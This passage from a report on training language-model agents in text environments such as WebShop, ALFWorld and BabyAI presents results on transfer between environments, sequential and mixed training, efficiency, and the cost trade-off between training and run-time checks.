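| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 | +3.1 |
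| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** | −3.2 |

The average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points elsewhere. The gain elsewhere falls to 1.7 points without BabyAI as a test environment, and the untrained model already did well on BabyAI. Qwen2.5-3B similarly gained 50.7 points in the training environment and 3.3 points elsewhere.

Some skills transferred to other environments. Training in SearchQA raised the model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, apparently because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search box. But the same training lowered its ALFWorld score by 9.8 points.

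Training in BabyAI cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's reliance on the list of available actions that BabyAI gives at every step. This may be part of the cause, but the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training. Removing such a list can lower scores even when the task stays the same. When Che and colleagues did this in their audit, using ALFWorld, the score of their model trained on true observations fell from 37.3% to 9.0%, although the untrained model's score also fell, to almost zero.

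Within one environment, skills learned on easier tasks carried over well to harder ones. The 7B model's score on WebShop's harder tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5 after it trained only on the easier ones. Training also made agents more efficient. When the 3B model trained on BabyAI's easier tasks, its average number of turns there fell from 10.8 to 4.2, and its tokens per run fell from 625 to 161, so it also wrote less on each turn.

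Training in more environments may therefore work better than relying on transfer. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment and then another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. The score in the first environment fell by an average of only two points. The largest drop was in TextCraft, from 80.9 to 71.6, after training in SearchQA. Training in all five environments, one after another or mixed together, also gave strong results in each. But this agent was tested only in environments where it had trained, so these results provide little evidence of how it would perform in a sixth.

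### Training or help at run time

A trained agent needs no second model to check its actions and may finish tasks in fewer turns. Training can also improve exploration, as Schmied and colleagues found with agents that had kept pressing familiar buttons. Training by imitation seems less dependable, since GroundAct's small model still rarely succeeded afterwards at tasks that needed a partner.

Training saves money only if the environment stays the same long enough to recover the cost. Suppose that training an agent to use a shop's website costs $10,000 and replaces run-time checks that cost 5 cents per task. The developer breaks even after 200,000 tasks. If the shop redesigns its website after 50,000 tasks and the agent has to train again, the developer has recovered only $2,500 of the $10,000. With run-time checks, the agent might adapt by reading the new page. GLAM's trouble with "move ahead"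 suggests that even a small change of wording can undo much of the benefit of training.

The agent also needs an environment to practice in. GLAM needed hundreds of thousands of steps, which are easy to run in a text game but impossible with real pans of hot oil. An agent that trains in a simulation learns the simulation's rules, including any that are wrong.

Changing what a model has learned requires more training, which may affect its other abilities, whereas a person can correct a written record directly. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning*, training on the exact wording of ALFWorld's observations lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a general knowledge test from 77.3% to 67.2%. Reinforcement learning lowered it less, to 74.9%.

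Developers can also combine the two. An agent could learn through practice to check the hob before leaving the kitchen, while its harness supplies the current temperature and records which knob controls which burner. The habit would be useful in any kitchen, and a developer could replace the record when the hob changed. The transfer results suggest that the agent should practise with many hobs and wordings of its commands, or it may learn a habit that works only in the kitchen where it trained.
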